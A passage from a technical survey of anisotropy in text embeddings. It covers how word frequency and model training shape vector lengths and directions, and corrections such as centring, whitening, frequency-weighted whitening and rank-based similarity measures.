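Adding the same vector μ to every output vector changes every token's score by the same amount, μ · h, so the probabilities don't change. If a model has separate input and output tables, the training loss therefore doesn't determine the mean of the output vectors. Adding μ can still change the cosines a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96.

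Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, use this freedom to prevent training from breaking down. The average score is μ · h, where μ is now the mean output vector. A large μ can therefore make all the scores large, and computers store large numbers less precisely. In one example, one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, which gives the first token a probability of 0.14. Rounding its score to 128 lowers that probability to 0.09.

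They tried to fix this in two ways, by subtracting the mean output vector μ after every training step and by adding a penalty proportional to ‖μ‖² to the loss. They compared both with existing methods by training models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. For the largest model without weight tying, the loss averaged over the seven rates was 0.41 above the loss at the best rate. Subtracting the mean reduced this gap to 0.06. The penalty and an existing method that caps the scores did about as well.

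Gao and colleagues described degeneration in models with weight tying, but the unmodified models developed large offsets at high learning rates even without it.

Training settings can also affect how much of the variance is concentrated in a few directions. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every training step. Lowering weight decay substantially reduced the output table's effective rank, a measure of how many directions its vectors use, but had no consistent effect on the model's performance.

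### Hidden states: the dispute over attention

Rare tokens do not seem to be the whole explanation for anisotropy, because models that read and predict single characters have few rare symbols but are also anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested several character-based and byte-based models. All had high average cosines between hidden states in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes tended to have the highest. Transformers for speech were anisotropic too, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Image models varied, with low averages in two transformers and in most networks built on convolutions instead of attention.

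Godey and colleagues suggest that the cause is self-attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The model computes a query vector and a key vector from each token's hidden state. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the second token gets in the first token's new vector. Attention is sharp when a few tokens receive nearly all the weight.

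They first added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. The longer this vector was, the sharper the attention became, and the outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. They then followed a version of BERT through training. In almost every attention head (one of several sets of queries and keys in each layer), the mean query and the mean key came to point in similar or opposite directions as attention became sharper. They conclude that training favours sharp attention and that the vectors drift because this makes attention sharper.

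The alignment of the two means doesn't produce sharp attention by itself, though. Write each key as the mean key k̄ plus a deviation dⱼ. The score that a query q gives to token j is then

q · kⱼ = q · k̄ + q · dⱼ

The mean key k̄ adds the same term, q · k̄, to every token's attention score, so it doesn't affect how attention is distributed, just as a common shift in the output vectors doesn't affect predictions. A long mean query can sharpen attention, because its dot product with dⱼ differs between tokens. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations and haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

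They also report that in some models, including GPT-2, a layer's average cosine did not correlate significantly with the length of its mean vector. They take this as a sign that a common drift doesn't always explain anisotropy. But a layer with a longer mean vector can have a lower average cosine if its vectors deviate much more from that mean, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out a mean offset.

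In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large models in the Pythia family have isotropic embeddings, although they are transformers with ordinary self-attention. They followed the models through training and concluded that training adjusts the large models' final layer normalisation in a way that makes the embeddings isotropic. Layer normalisation standardises each hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another, so it can shrink a rogue dimension or cancel a mean offset.

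The Pythia models are a counterexample to the claim that every transformer must produce anisotropic embeddings. Transformer layers could still tend towards anisotropy, because the final normalisation could correct it just before the output, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

### Frequency, curvature and gradients

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a cause for variance concentration. They assume that, within a small neighbourhood, embeddings lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Near any point, such a surface is almost flat. For example, the curve y = x²/2 is 0.125 above its tangent at the origin when x = 0.5, which is a quarter of x. When x = 0.1, the curve is 0.005 above the tangent, which is only a twentieth of x.

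Gradients have the same imbalance because the gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to the vectors that enter the layer. If these vectors stay within a small distance r of a central point, their parts along the tangent directions are of size r and their parts at right angles to the surface are of size r². Training therefore changes the weights mostly along the tangent directions. The layer's output then depends more on those directions, which strengthens the next gradients along them.

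Word frequency matters because it affects r. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token vector was from its average position across the later checkpoints of several models. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

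To test the idea about gradients, Bernas and colleagues took ten models and found the directions in which the hidden states varied most during the first 30% of training, which they used as a stand-in for the tangent directions. Early gradients were typically at least ten times as strong per dimension along these directions as along the same number of perpendicular ones. This ratio usually fell later in training, for example from 21 to 2.3 in the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT model. They infer that anisotropy forms mainly early in training and then persists because later updates are small.

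These results are stronger evidence for the link between gradients and variance concentration than for the role of curvature. A layer's gradient is built from its input vectors, so it would tend to be strong in the directions where those vectors vary most, even if the vectors didn't lie on a curved surface.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of the proposed causes don't compete, because they apply to different vectors or different forms of anisotropy:

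| Proposed cause | Vectors it concerns | Form of anisotropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random words in SGNS | Static word and context vectors | Mean offset |
| Common enemy effect with Adam | A language model's output table, and its input table if tied | Mean offset |
| Sharp attention | Hidden states, queries and keys | Mainly mean offset |
| Gradients along tangent directions | Hidden states and layer weights | Variance concentration |

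The common enemy effect and Adam are parts of the same explanation, because the effect explains which way rare tokens are pushed and Adam explains why those pushes don't cancel.

That explanation doesn't extend to the hidden states of a model with separate input and output tables. The gradient that reaches a hidden state is a weighted sum of the output vectors, and the weights add up to zero, so any component the vectors all share cancels out. Shifting all the output vectors equally therefore can't affect the rest of the network, apart from rounding errors. With weight tying, the shifted vectors are also the network's inputs, and Godey and colleagues' experiment with an untrained layer suggests that the layers would preserve the shift or increase it slightly.

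However, hidden states can be anisotropic even when the input vectors aren't shifted. Qwen3-32B's input vectors had only a small mean offset in Shravan's comparison, but the hidden states of the smaller Qwen3-8B have a very large one. If Qwen3-8B's input vectors also have a small offset, nearly all of the offset in its hidden states arises inside the layers. Attention may be responsible, but none of these experiments separates its effect from that of the other parts of a trained transformer.

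## How does a word's frequency affect its vector?

Frequency affects both the length and the direction of a word's vector, and cosine similarity removes only the effect on length. In static embeddings, frequent words tend to have high cosines with each other even when nothing in the text connects them. In BERT, cosines tend to be lower for pairs of frequent words than for pairs of rare words, even when people judge the pairs to be equally similar in meaning.

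### Frequency, context and length

In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Month names in these texts mostly give the date of a school or conference, so they appear in similar contexts, though at different frequencies.

| Word | Occurrences | Length of vector |
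|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| march | 37 | 4.90 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

Among the first three words, the more frequent ones have longer vectors. *May* doesn't fit this pattern because it is usually a verb here and appears in many kinds of sentences. During training, a word's neighbours pull on its vector, and these pulls add up if the neighbours are alike and partly cancel if they vary. Across the whole vocabulary, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, because very common words tend to have very mixed contexts.

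Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated the two influences by editing the Wikipedia text used for training. For example, they replaced each occurrence of *protestant* with one of several invented words, PROTESTANT_1, PROTESTANT_2 and so on, each about half as frequent as the one before. The invented words had the same kinds of contexts, but the more frequent ones had longer vectors. In a second experiment, they kept a word's frequency fixed and put a growing share of its occurrences in random places. The vector's length fell roughly linearly as that share grew. Both experiments used CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from its neighbours, so the exact relationship may differ in SGNS.

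### Length as information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give a formula for what length measures in SGNS. The information gain of a word w is

KL(w) = Σ p(c | w) log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ], summed over all words c

where p(c | w) is the share of c among the neighbours of w, and p(c) is its share of the whole text. The gain is zero if the neighbours of w are a typical sample of the text, and large if w keeps unusual company. In a collection of 17 million words, it was 0.04 for *the* and 11.31 for *rajonas*.

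To connect this to length, imagine a word whose neighbours are a perfectly typical sample, with vector w₀, and let d = w − w₀. If SGNS fits the text perfectly, then

log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ] = d · c − A

where c now also stands for the context vector and A is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The information gain is the average of this expression over the neighbours of w. Let c̄ be the average context vector over the whole text and G the covariance matrix of the context vectors. When d is small:

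1. The constant A is about d · c̄ + ½ dᵀGd.
2. The neighbours of w have context vectors that lean towards d, with an average of about c̄ + Gd, so the average of d · c is about d · c̄ + dᵀGd.
3. Subtracting the first result from the second gives KL(w) ≈ ½ dᵀGd.

If the context vectors vary about equally in all directions and w₀ is short, the information gain is proportional to ‖w‖². Oyama and colleagues tested this simple version on 300-dimensional vectors and found that a straight line explained 83% of the variation among words with more than 1,000 occurrences. The theory also applies to the last layer of language models, and the relationship held approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though less clearly than in SGNS.

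Rare words can look informative by chance. Suppose a word occurs once, with two neighbours that each make up 0.1% of the text. Its information gain is log(0.5 / 0.001), or 6.2. But a second occurrence might have had two different neighbours. When Oyama and colleagues shuffled the words of the text, which removes every real association, rare words still had a high information gain. To correct vector length for this effect, they subtracted a value from each squared length that was near the bottom of the range for words of similar frequency. This raised the chance that a random proper noun scored higher than a random verb from 66% to 84%.

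### What cosine discards

The cosine divides by length, so it discards this information about how specific a word is. For example, the cosine of *cat* and *munchkin*, a breed of cat, can't show which word is more general. The more general word tends to have the shorter vector, but frequency also affects length. In tests on such pairs, Oyama and colleagues found that choosing the word with the smaller raw squared length was right 94% of the time when the general word was the more frequent one, but only 25% when it was the rarer one. After the correction, these figures were 76% and 62%.

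Length also matters when a program adds word vectors to represent a sentence. In the physics abstracts, *black* (as in *black hole*) has length 3.24 and *also* has length 1.67. If the two vectors were at right angles, their sum would be 27 degrees from *black* and 63 degrees from *also*. If the program first scaled both to length one, the sum would be 45 degrees from each, so *also* would count as much as *black*.

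### Frequency in direction

Wilson and Schakel's invented words also show that a word's frequency affects the direction of its vector. They split *the* into 18 copies with different frequencies. The rarer a copy was, the lower its cosine with the most frequent copy. All the copies appeared in the same kinds of contexts, so meaning can't explain the difference.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, looked for the effect across a whole vocabulary. They trained SGNS, GloVe and fastText on English Wikipedia, grouped the words by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. With all three methods, pairs of very frequent words had the highest average cosine.

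Frequent words might have high cosines because they really are closer in meaning. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings. In shuffled text no word is associated with any other, so the average cosine should be the same whatever the words' frequencies. But frequent words still had high cosines with each other. Cosine depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings they tried, and Euclidean distance also depended on frequency.

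In shuffled text, every word has the same expected neighbours, so the ideal vector is the same for every word. A frequent word has enough neighbours for its vector to get close to this ideal, while a rare word's vector depends on the few neighbours it happened to have. The first two principal components of the SGNS vectors separated words by frequency in both the original and the shuffled text, and more clearly in the shuffled text. A direction that explains a lot of variance may therefore reflect how common words are instead of what they mean. Word frequency also distorts gender bias scores computed from cosines.

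*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warns that words of similar frequency have higher cosines than their meanings justify. Valentini and colleagues' results on the original text support this for GloVe, where very common words had low cosines with very rare ones, but words of the same frequency had moderate to high cosines. In SGNS and fastText, the distortion mainly raised cosines between frequent words.

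### Rare words

A rare word's nearest neighbours can be unreliable because its vector is learned from few examples. Wilson and Schakel scattered a meaningless word, VOID, at random through Wikipedia and split it into copies of decreasing frequency. All the copies should have had the same vector, but the vectors of the seventh and later copies were nearly at right angles to one another. Going by the paper's settings, the seventh copy occurred almost 19,000 times. This is an extreme case, because VOID can occur next to any word. A word with a few typical contexts needs far fewer occurrences for a reliable vector.

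*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) reports a similar test with real words and parts of words. Each had a duplicate that was used in the same way, so the two should have had nearly the same vector. In a GPT-style model, the similarity of their vectors depended mainly on how often the rarer version occurred.

Rare words can also have high cosines with each other even when their meanings are unrelated. About half the vocabulary of the physics abstracts occurred only once. The cosines between random pairs of these words centred on about 0.5, compared with 0.23 for random pairs of words that occurred more than once. *FRAGE* (2018) found that rare and popular words occupied different regions of an embedding space, even though many of the rare words were hyphenated compounds or other forms of popular ones. The paper suggests this happens because training seldom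 updates a rare word's vector.

Retraining on the same text can't fully show whether a rare word's neighbours are reliable, because every run uses the same few sentences that contain the word. Training on bootstrap samples of the text, as Antoniak and Mimno did, is a better test.

*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that a difference in frequency between two words made similarity estimates from contextual embeddings worse. Models also split rare words into several tokens more often than common ones, and this splitting lowered the quality of the estimates for many types of words.

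### Token vectors in language models

Storing frequency in its output vectors helps a language model predict tokens, since common tokens are likelier than rare ones in almost any context. The model's last layer normalisation can add the same learned vector b to every hidden state, so the score of a token with output vector e includes e · b in every context. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that e · b closely follows word frequency in GPT-2. Removing the direction of b from the output vectors made them more isotropic.

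In BERT, the hidden states before the prediction step were nearly perpendicular to b, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. The frequency direction therefore distorts cosines between output vectors much more than cosines between contextual embeddings. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that only a few directions of the output vectors strongly reflect a token's average probability, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

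How vector length changes with word frequency depends on the model. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that in BERT's input table, the average length is 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for the rarest of four frequency groups. In an early version of OLMo-1B, output vectors get longer as word frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences and then get shorter, much as in the physics abstracts. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that with separate input and output tables, nearly all of the same model's input vectors stay between 0.8 and 1.0 in length.

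Current models also differ in how vector length relates to frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) compared the two among the tokens for single bytes that make up non-English characters. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was −0.65 for input vectors and 0.55 for output vectors. In a MiniMax model, it was only 0.06 for output vectors, and the length of input vectors predicted frequency better. Anyone estimating frequency from length therefore needs to check first whether to use the input or output vectors.

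Vectors still carry information about frequency after they are all made equally long. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that layer normalisation equalised the lengths of token vectors, but token counts could still be recovered afterwards. In one attention head, a score that depends only on the token had a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency.

### Frequent words in BERT

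Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether the cosine similarity between a word's BERT embeddings depends on the word's frequency when meaning is held constant (*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, 2022). They used Word-in-Context (WiC), which contains about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with either the same meaning in both or a different meaning in each. For example, *carry* has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". For each pair, they computed the cosine between the word's two contextual embeddings. They then fitted separate regressions to the same-meaning and different-meaning pairs.

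In both groups, the cosine fell as frequency rose, even after controlling for the word's number of senses in WordNet, whether it was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. With these controls, each doubling of frequency went with a cosine about 0.010 lower for same-meaning pairs and 0.013 lower for different-meaning pairs. If one word is a thousand times as frequent as another, its cosine would be about 0.10 to 0.13 lower.

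The difference matters when a program applies one threshold to all words. Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the training pairs, a cosine of 0.8, and counted every pair above it as having the same meaning. The results matched the human labels about 66% of the time. In the most frequent tenth of the pairs, people labeled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% were above the threshold.

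In a second set of sentence pairs, people had rated the similarity of the two words from 1 to 10. Some pairs used the same word twice, and others used different words, such as *dance* and *sing*. With the ratings and the number of senses controlled for, each doubling of frequency lowered the cosine by 0.016 for two uses of the same word and by 0.008 for two different words.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how widely the embeddings of a word's occurrences spread. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences from Wikipedia and found the smallest sphere that contained all ten of the word's embeddings. The sphere's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62. Among the WiC words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone 45%, and both together 58%.

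### From spread to lower cosines

Zhou and colleagues give a two-dimensional argument for why a wider spread could make cosines too low. Suppose a word's embeddings lie in a disc of radius r, centred at a distance R from the origin. Seen from the origin, the disc covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r / R). Suppose also that a second word's vector lies along one edge of this angle, and that people consider two uses similar when their cosine is at least 0.8, or their angle at most 37 degrees. If r / R is 0.5, the disc covers 60 degrees, and 61% of that angle is within 37 degrees of the second word's vector. Increasing r / R to 0.8 widens the disc's angle to 106 degrees and reduces the share to 35%.

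The argument assumes that the second word stays exactly at the edge as the disc grows. If that word were in the middle, a larger disc would have a different effect. We can also infer little from the argument about 768 dimensions, where most directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why two uses of the *same* frequent word have a low cosine.

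The formula for a mean offset does explain this, in any number of dimensions. If a word's embeddings have similar lengths, the average cosine between two of its occurrences is roughly the squared length of their mean divided by their average squared length. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* gives both quantities for the middle layer of a BERT model:

| Token | Occurrences | Squared length of the mean | Average squared length | Implied average cosine |
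|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 8,484 | 334.7 | 471.2 | 0.71 |
| once | 5,022 | 239.9 | 494.1 | 0.49 |
| winked | 229 | 404.5 | 485.6 | 0.83 |
| jewel | 157 | 292.7 | 500.2 | 0.59 |

The average squared length of a token's contextualized embeddings hardly differs between tokens, so a token whose embeddings are more spread out must have a mean closer to the origin. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* found that spread increased with frequency in all six models it tested, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though the largest had only 355 million parameters. But frequency doesn't determine the spread of an individual token, as *because* and *jewel* show.

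### Are the low cosines a mistake?

Frequent words occur in more varied contexts, and contextual embeddings are supposed to reflect context. Two uses of *once* may have the same dictionary meaning but differ in grammar, topic and tone. A low cosine between them is a mistake if the cosine is meant to measure word meaning alone, but it may accurately reflect how different the two sentences are. A word's number of WordNet senses doesn't capture this variety, so controlling for it can't rule out this explanation.

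Frequency also adds little to the prediction of human ratings. Adding it to a regression that used the cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same raised the explained variation in the ratings from 44.3% to 44.6%. At the same cosine, people rated more frequent words as more similar, by 0.076 points on the 10-point scale for each doubling of frequency. The bias therefore seems real, but it explains very little of the difference between cosines and human ratings.

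The regressions can't show whether frequency itself causes the low cosines. A better test would be to replace some words in BERT's training text with invented copies of different frequencies, as Wilson and Schakel did for word2vec, and retrain BERT. If rarer copies had higher cosines between their occurrences, varied contexts couldn't explain the difference.

### Discounting by frequency

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, propose a correction. They averaged each word's BERT embeddings and found that the average vector was longer for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for function words such as *the*. They suspected that dividing by these greater lengths makes the cosines too small, so they adjust the cosine with a factor α for each word:

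adjusted cosine = cos(x, y) / (α(x) α(y)), where α = 1 + m (b − log frequency)

For ordinary words, m is 0.00427 and b is 4.821. For example, a word with a log frequency of 10 has an α of 0.978, which raises a cosine of 0.53 between two of its occurrences to 0.554, above the threshold of 0.545. The values of m, b and the threshold were chosen to fit the WiC training pairs.

But length can't be the cause of the low cosines, because cosine doesn't depend on length. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* found the opposite trend, with shorter mean vectors for more frequent tokens. This may be because it looked at single tokens, while Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues looked at whole words. BERT splits many rare words into several tokens, and averaging their vectors would make a rare word's vector shorter.

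The correction can work without this explanation, because it amounts to lowering the threshold for frequent words. It roughly halved the rate at which cosines fell with frequency. On WiC pairs that Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues hadn't used to choose the values, recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that the program found) rose from 0.75 to 0.84. Precision (the share of pairs it labelled as same-meaning that really were) fell from 0.64 to 0.61, and F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.68 to 0.71. If half of these pairs have the same meaning, as in the training set, accuracy with the correction works out at about 65%, slightly below the 67% for the ordinary cosine. So the correction finds more same-meaning pairs mainly by accepting more pairs of both kinds. The researchers tested it only on BERT and only on WiC.

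## Do centring, whitening or other measures make cosine more reliable?

Centring, whitening and similar corrections often make cosine more reliable for vectors taken straight from a language model, but they help less consistently with static embeddings. They do little or nothing for embedding models trained to compare texts by cosine. Centring subtracts the mean vector, while whitening or removing the leading components also reduces how much of the variance lies in a few directions. Each correction removes or shrinks part of every vector, which does harm if that part carried meaning.

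### Subtracting the mean

Centring means computing the average μ of all the vectors and subtracting it from each one. The assumption is that a component shared by all words can't help to tell them apart. If the deviations from the mean are equally long and perpendicular to it, centring changes the cosines but not their order. The order can change when some deviations are longer than others. In this example the mean is (4, 0):

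| | Original vector | Original cosine with *pet* | Centred vector | Centred cosine with *pet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | (4, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| fare | (4, −1) | 0.88 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| kitten | (4, 4) | 0.86 | (0, 4) | 1 |
| lorry | (4, −4) | 0.51 | (0, −4) | −1 |

Centring changes the nearest neighbour of *pet* from *fare* to *kitten*. *Fare* was nearest before centring because both words are close to the mean, whereas *kitten* deviates from the mean in the same direction as *pet*.

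Centring can also exaggerate small differences between words. In the example, it turns the slight difference between *pet* and *fare* into an angle of 180 degrees. If their second coordinates were 1 and −1 by chance, the original cosine of 0.88 would describe the two words better. The centred direction of any word close to the mean is unreliable for the same reason.

Centring doesn't change the difference between two vectors, so Euclidean distances and analogy offsets stay the same.

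### Removing the leading components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several sets of static embeddings and found that the mean vector was between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. After centring, a few directions still held much of the variation. Their method removes both:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every vector.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on of the centred vectors.
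3. Remove each vector's part along the first D components:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to D

They recommend setting D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, or 3 for 300-dimensional vectors. Analysts usually do the opposite, keeping the strongest components and discarding the weakest as noise. They argue that the leading components of word embeddings largely reflect word frequency. Valentini and colleagues later found the same in SGNS vectors trained on shuffled text, where meaning can't be the cause.

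The correction raised the correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.010 for word2vec and 0.024 for GloVe across seven datasets. GloVe's correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.408 to 0.450, and its correlation with a set of rare words rose from 0.464 to 0.520. Its correlation with one small set, RG65, fell from 0.770 to 0.744, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent. Analogy accuracy rose by only about 0.4 percentage points, presumably because subtracting one word vector from another already cancels whatever they share.

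Leading components can also carry meaning or grammar. Musil and Mareček found that the first one typically separates verbs from nouns. Removing it would bring *run* closer to nouns. Choosing D, the number of components to remove, therefore means guessing how many are mostly noise.

### Whitening

Whitening keeps all the components but gives them equal variance. If the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances, the whitened vector is

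z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

Whitening rotates the centred vectors to their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. The centred vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. This helps if the second axis carries meaning that the much larger first axis was hiding, but if the second axis is noise, whitening has made that noise a hundred times as large relative to the first axis.

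Whitening amounts to choosing a different inner product. With Σ as the covariance matrix, and with x and y measured from the mean, the dot product of two whitened vectors is xᵀΣ⁻¹y. This choice has a useful property. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix M changes their covariance to MΣMᵀ, and

(Mx)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (My) = xᵀΣ⁻¹y

Some ways of stretching the word vectors change their cosines without changing the SGNS loss, but they don't affect the cosines after whitening. Whitening removes this ambiguity by giving every direction equal variance, a convention that doesn't necessarily give the best measure of similarity.

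In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) used ZCA whitening, which rotates the whitened vectors back towards the original axes, because it changes the vectors as little as possible. Other versions of whitening would give the same cosines, since they differ only by a rotation. Ono and colleagues estimated the mean and covariance for each model from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Whitening reduced the average cosine to almost zero, from 0.997 in GPT-2 and 0.192 in GloVe. Centring alone would bring the average close to zero, so this drop is little evidence for whitening itself. Whitening also raised scores on similarity tests for the most anisotropic models, which is better evidence.

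One way to avoid amplifying noise is to whiten only some of the components. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) used whitened embeddings from Llama-2-7B to select training data, and got the best results with 768 dimensions after trying seven sizes from 128 to the full 4,096.

Standardising each coordinate, the remedy for rogue dimensions, equalises the variances of the original coordinates without rotating them first. How much it helps depends on how unevenly the vectors are spread across directions. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which describes a system for searching text, images, video and audio, applied it to text vectors from a language model. When their average cosine was 0.946, standardising raised the share of searches with the right item in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. A different input format lowered the average cosine to between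 0.61 and 0.64 and, without standardising, raised the share to 59.3%, about the same gain. Standardising these vectors as well raised it to 62.6%.

### Averages over a vocabulary or over running text

The mean and covariance of word vectors depend on which words are included and how often each is counted. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) notes that most corrections count every word in the vocabulary once. Linguists call the different words in a text types and their occurrences tokens. In large English collections, *the* is more than a million times as frequent as *isotropy*. A random sample of types contains mostly rare words like *scintillation*, *rubato* and *skookum*, while a random sample of tokens contains many common words like *the*, *of* and *four*.

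Word vectors also cluster by frequency, so the average over the vocabulary lies among the rare words and the average over running text among the common ones. Yokoi and colleagues use the second average. Their method is called Zipfian after Zipf's law, which describes how unequal word frequencies are. With p(w) as the frequency of word w and **w** as its vector, written as a row, the steps are:

1. Compute the weighted mean μ = Σ p(w) **w** over the vocabulary.
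2. Subtract it from every vector to get **w** − μ.
3. Multiply each centred vector by √p(w) and stack the results as the rows of a matrix A.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition A = USVᵀ.
5. Replace each word's vector with (**w** − μ)VS⁻¹.

The square root appears because the covariance multiplies coordinates in pairs. AᵀA then equals Σ p(w) (**w** − μ)ᵀ(**w** − μ), which is the covariance of the vectors over running text. If every word had the same frequency, the method would be ordinary whitening, apart from a constant factor.

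To test it, they added up the word vectors of each sentence and took the cosine between the sums. They compared the results with human ratings from STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs. They also tried two sets of word pairs. These are the correlations for GloVe:

| | STS-B (sentences) | WordSim-353 (words) | MEN (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.462 | 0.787 | 0.805 |
| Centring, all words equal | 0.452 | 0.754 | 0.781 |
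| Centring, weighted by frequency | 0.523 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Whitening, all words equal | 0.522 | 0.823 | 0.844 |
| Whitening, weighted by frequency | 0.669 | 0.809 | 0.840 |

Weighting by frequency makes a large difference for sentences. The weighted version also beat Mu and Viswanath's method (0.543) and an older method designed for sentences that gives rare words more weight (0.587). But for word pairs, ordinary whitening did slightly better than the weighted version, and ordinary centring made the cosines worse.

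Much of the difference between the two tests comes from vector length, which affects a sum of word vectors but not the cosine of two words. Suppose each vector is a single number, with one common word at 4 and nine rare words at 0. The common word makes up 91% of the text, and each rare word makes up 1%. The ordinary mean of the ten vectors is 0.4, and subtracting it leaves the common word with a length of 3.6 and each rare word with 0.4. The mean weighted by frequency is 3.64, and subtracting that leaves the common word with a length of 0.36 and each rare word with 3.64. Weighting the mean by frequency makes the vectors of common words shorter, so a common word like *the* contributes little to a sentence's vector and a rare word like *isotropy* contributes a lot.

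Yokoi and colleagues measured this effect by whitening GloVe in the ordinary way and then giving each vector the length it has after weighted whitening. On STS-B, using a different correlation measure (Pearson's), ordinary whitening scored 0.532, the mixture 0.648 and full weighted whitening 0.702. The new lengths alone therefore account for about two thirds of the gain, and the rest must come from the directions. On word pairs, however, the weighted directions did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the word-pair tests don't represent natural language well, but the results give no reason to prefer weighted whitening for comparing single words.

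With contextual embeddings, averaging over all the word occurrences in a text automatically gives common words more weight. This kind of whitening raised BERT's average score on seven sets of sentence pairs from 0.607 to 0.676. When the researchers cancelled the weighting by dividing each occurrence by its word's count, whitening lowered the score to 0.551.

They also propose a frequency-weighted measure of isotropy. Across original and corrected static embeddings, it had a correlation of 0.90 with the STS-B score, while average cosine and IsoScore had almost no correlation with it. This comparison favours the weighted measure because weighted whitening had already made some of the embeddings perfectly isotropic by that measure.

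### Measures that resist a dominant coordinate

Vectors can also be compared with a measure other than cosine, without correcting them first. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 measures on 19 encoders, which are models that turn a whole text into one vector. The tests used seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence implies the other. Parupudi grouped the encoders by whether their most variable coordinate held more or less than 1% of the total variance.

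| | Nine encoders with variance concentration | Ten other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of cosine with the labels | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative measure | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Cosine after removing ten leading components | 0.417 | 0.588 |

The gain of 0.055 slightly overstates the improvement, because the best alternative varied between encoders and datasets. But a single measure, the rank correlation between the two vectors' coordinates, still gained 0.053. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than the cosine, and the raw dot product did much worse.

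Rank correlation uses only the order of a vector's coordinates, so it doesn't matter how far the largest is ahead of the rest. Compare x = (50, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) with two other vectors:

| | Cosine with x | Rank correlation with x |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.99 | −0.14 |
| (−50, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | −0.96 | 0.14 |

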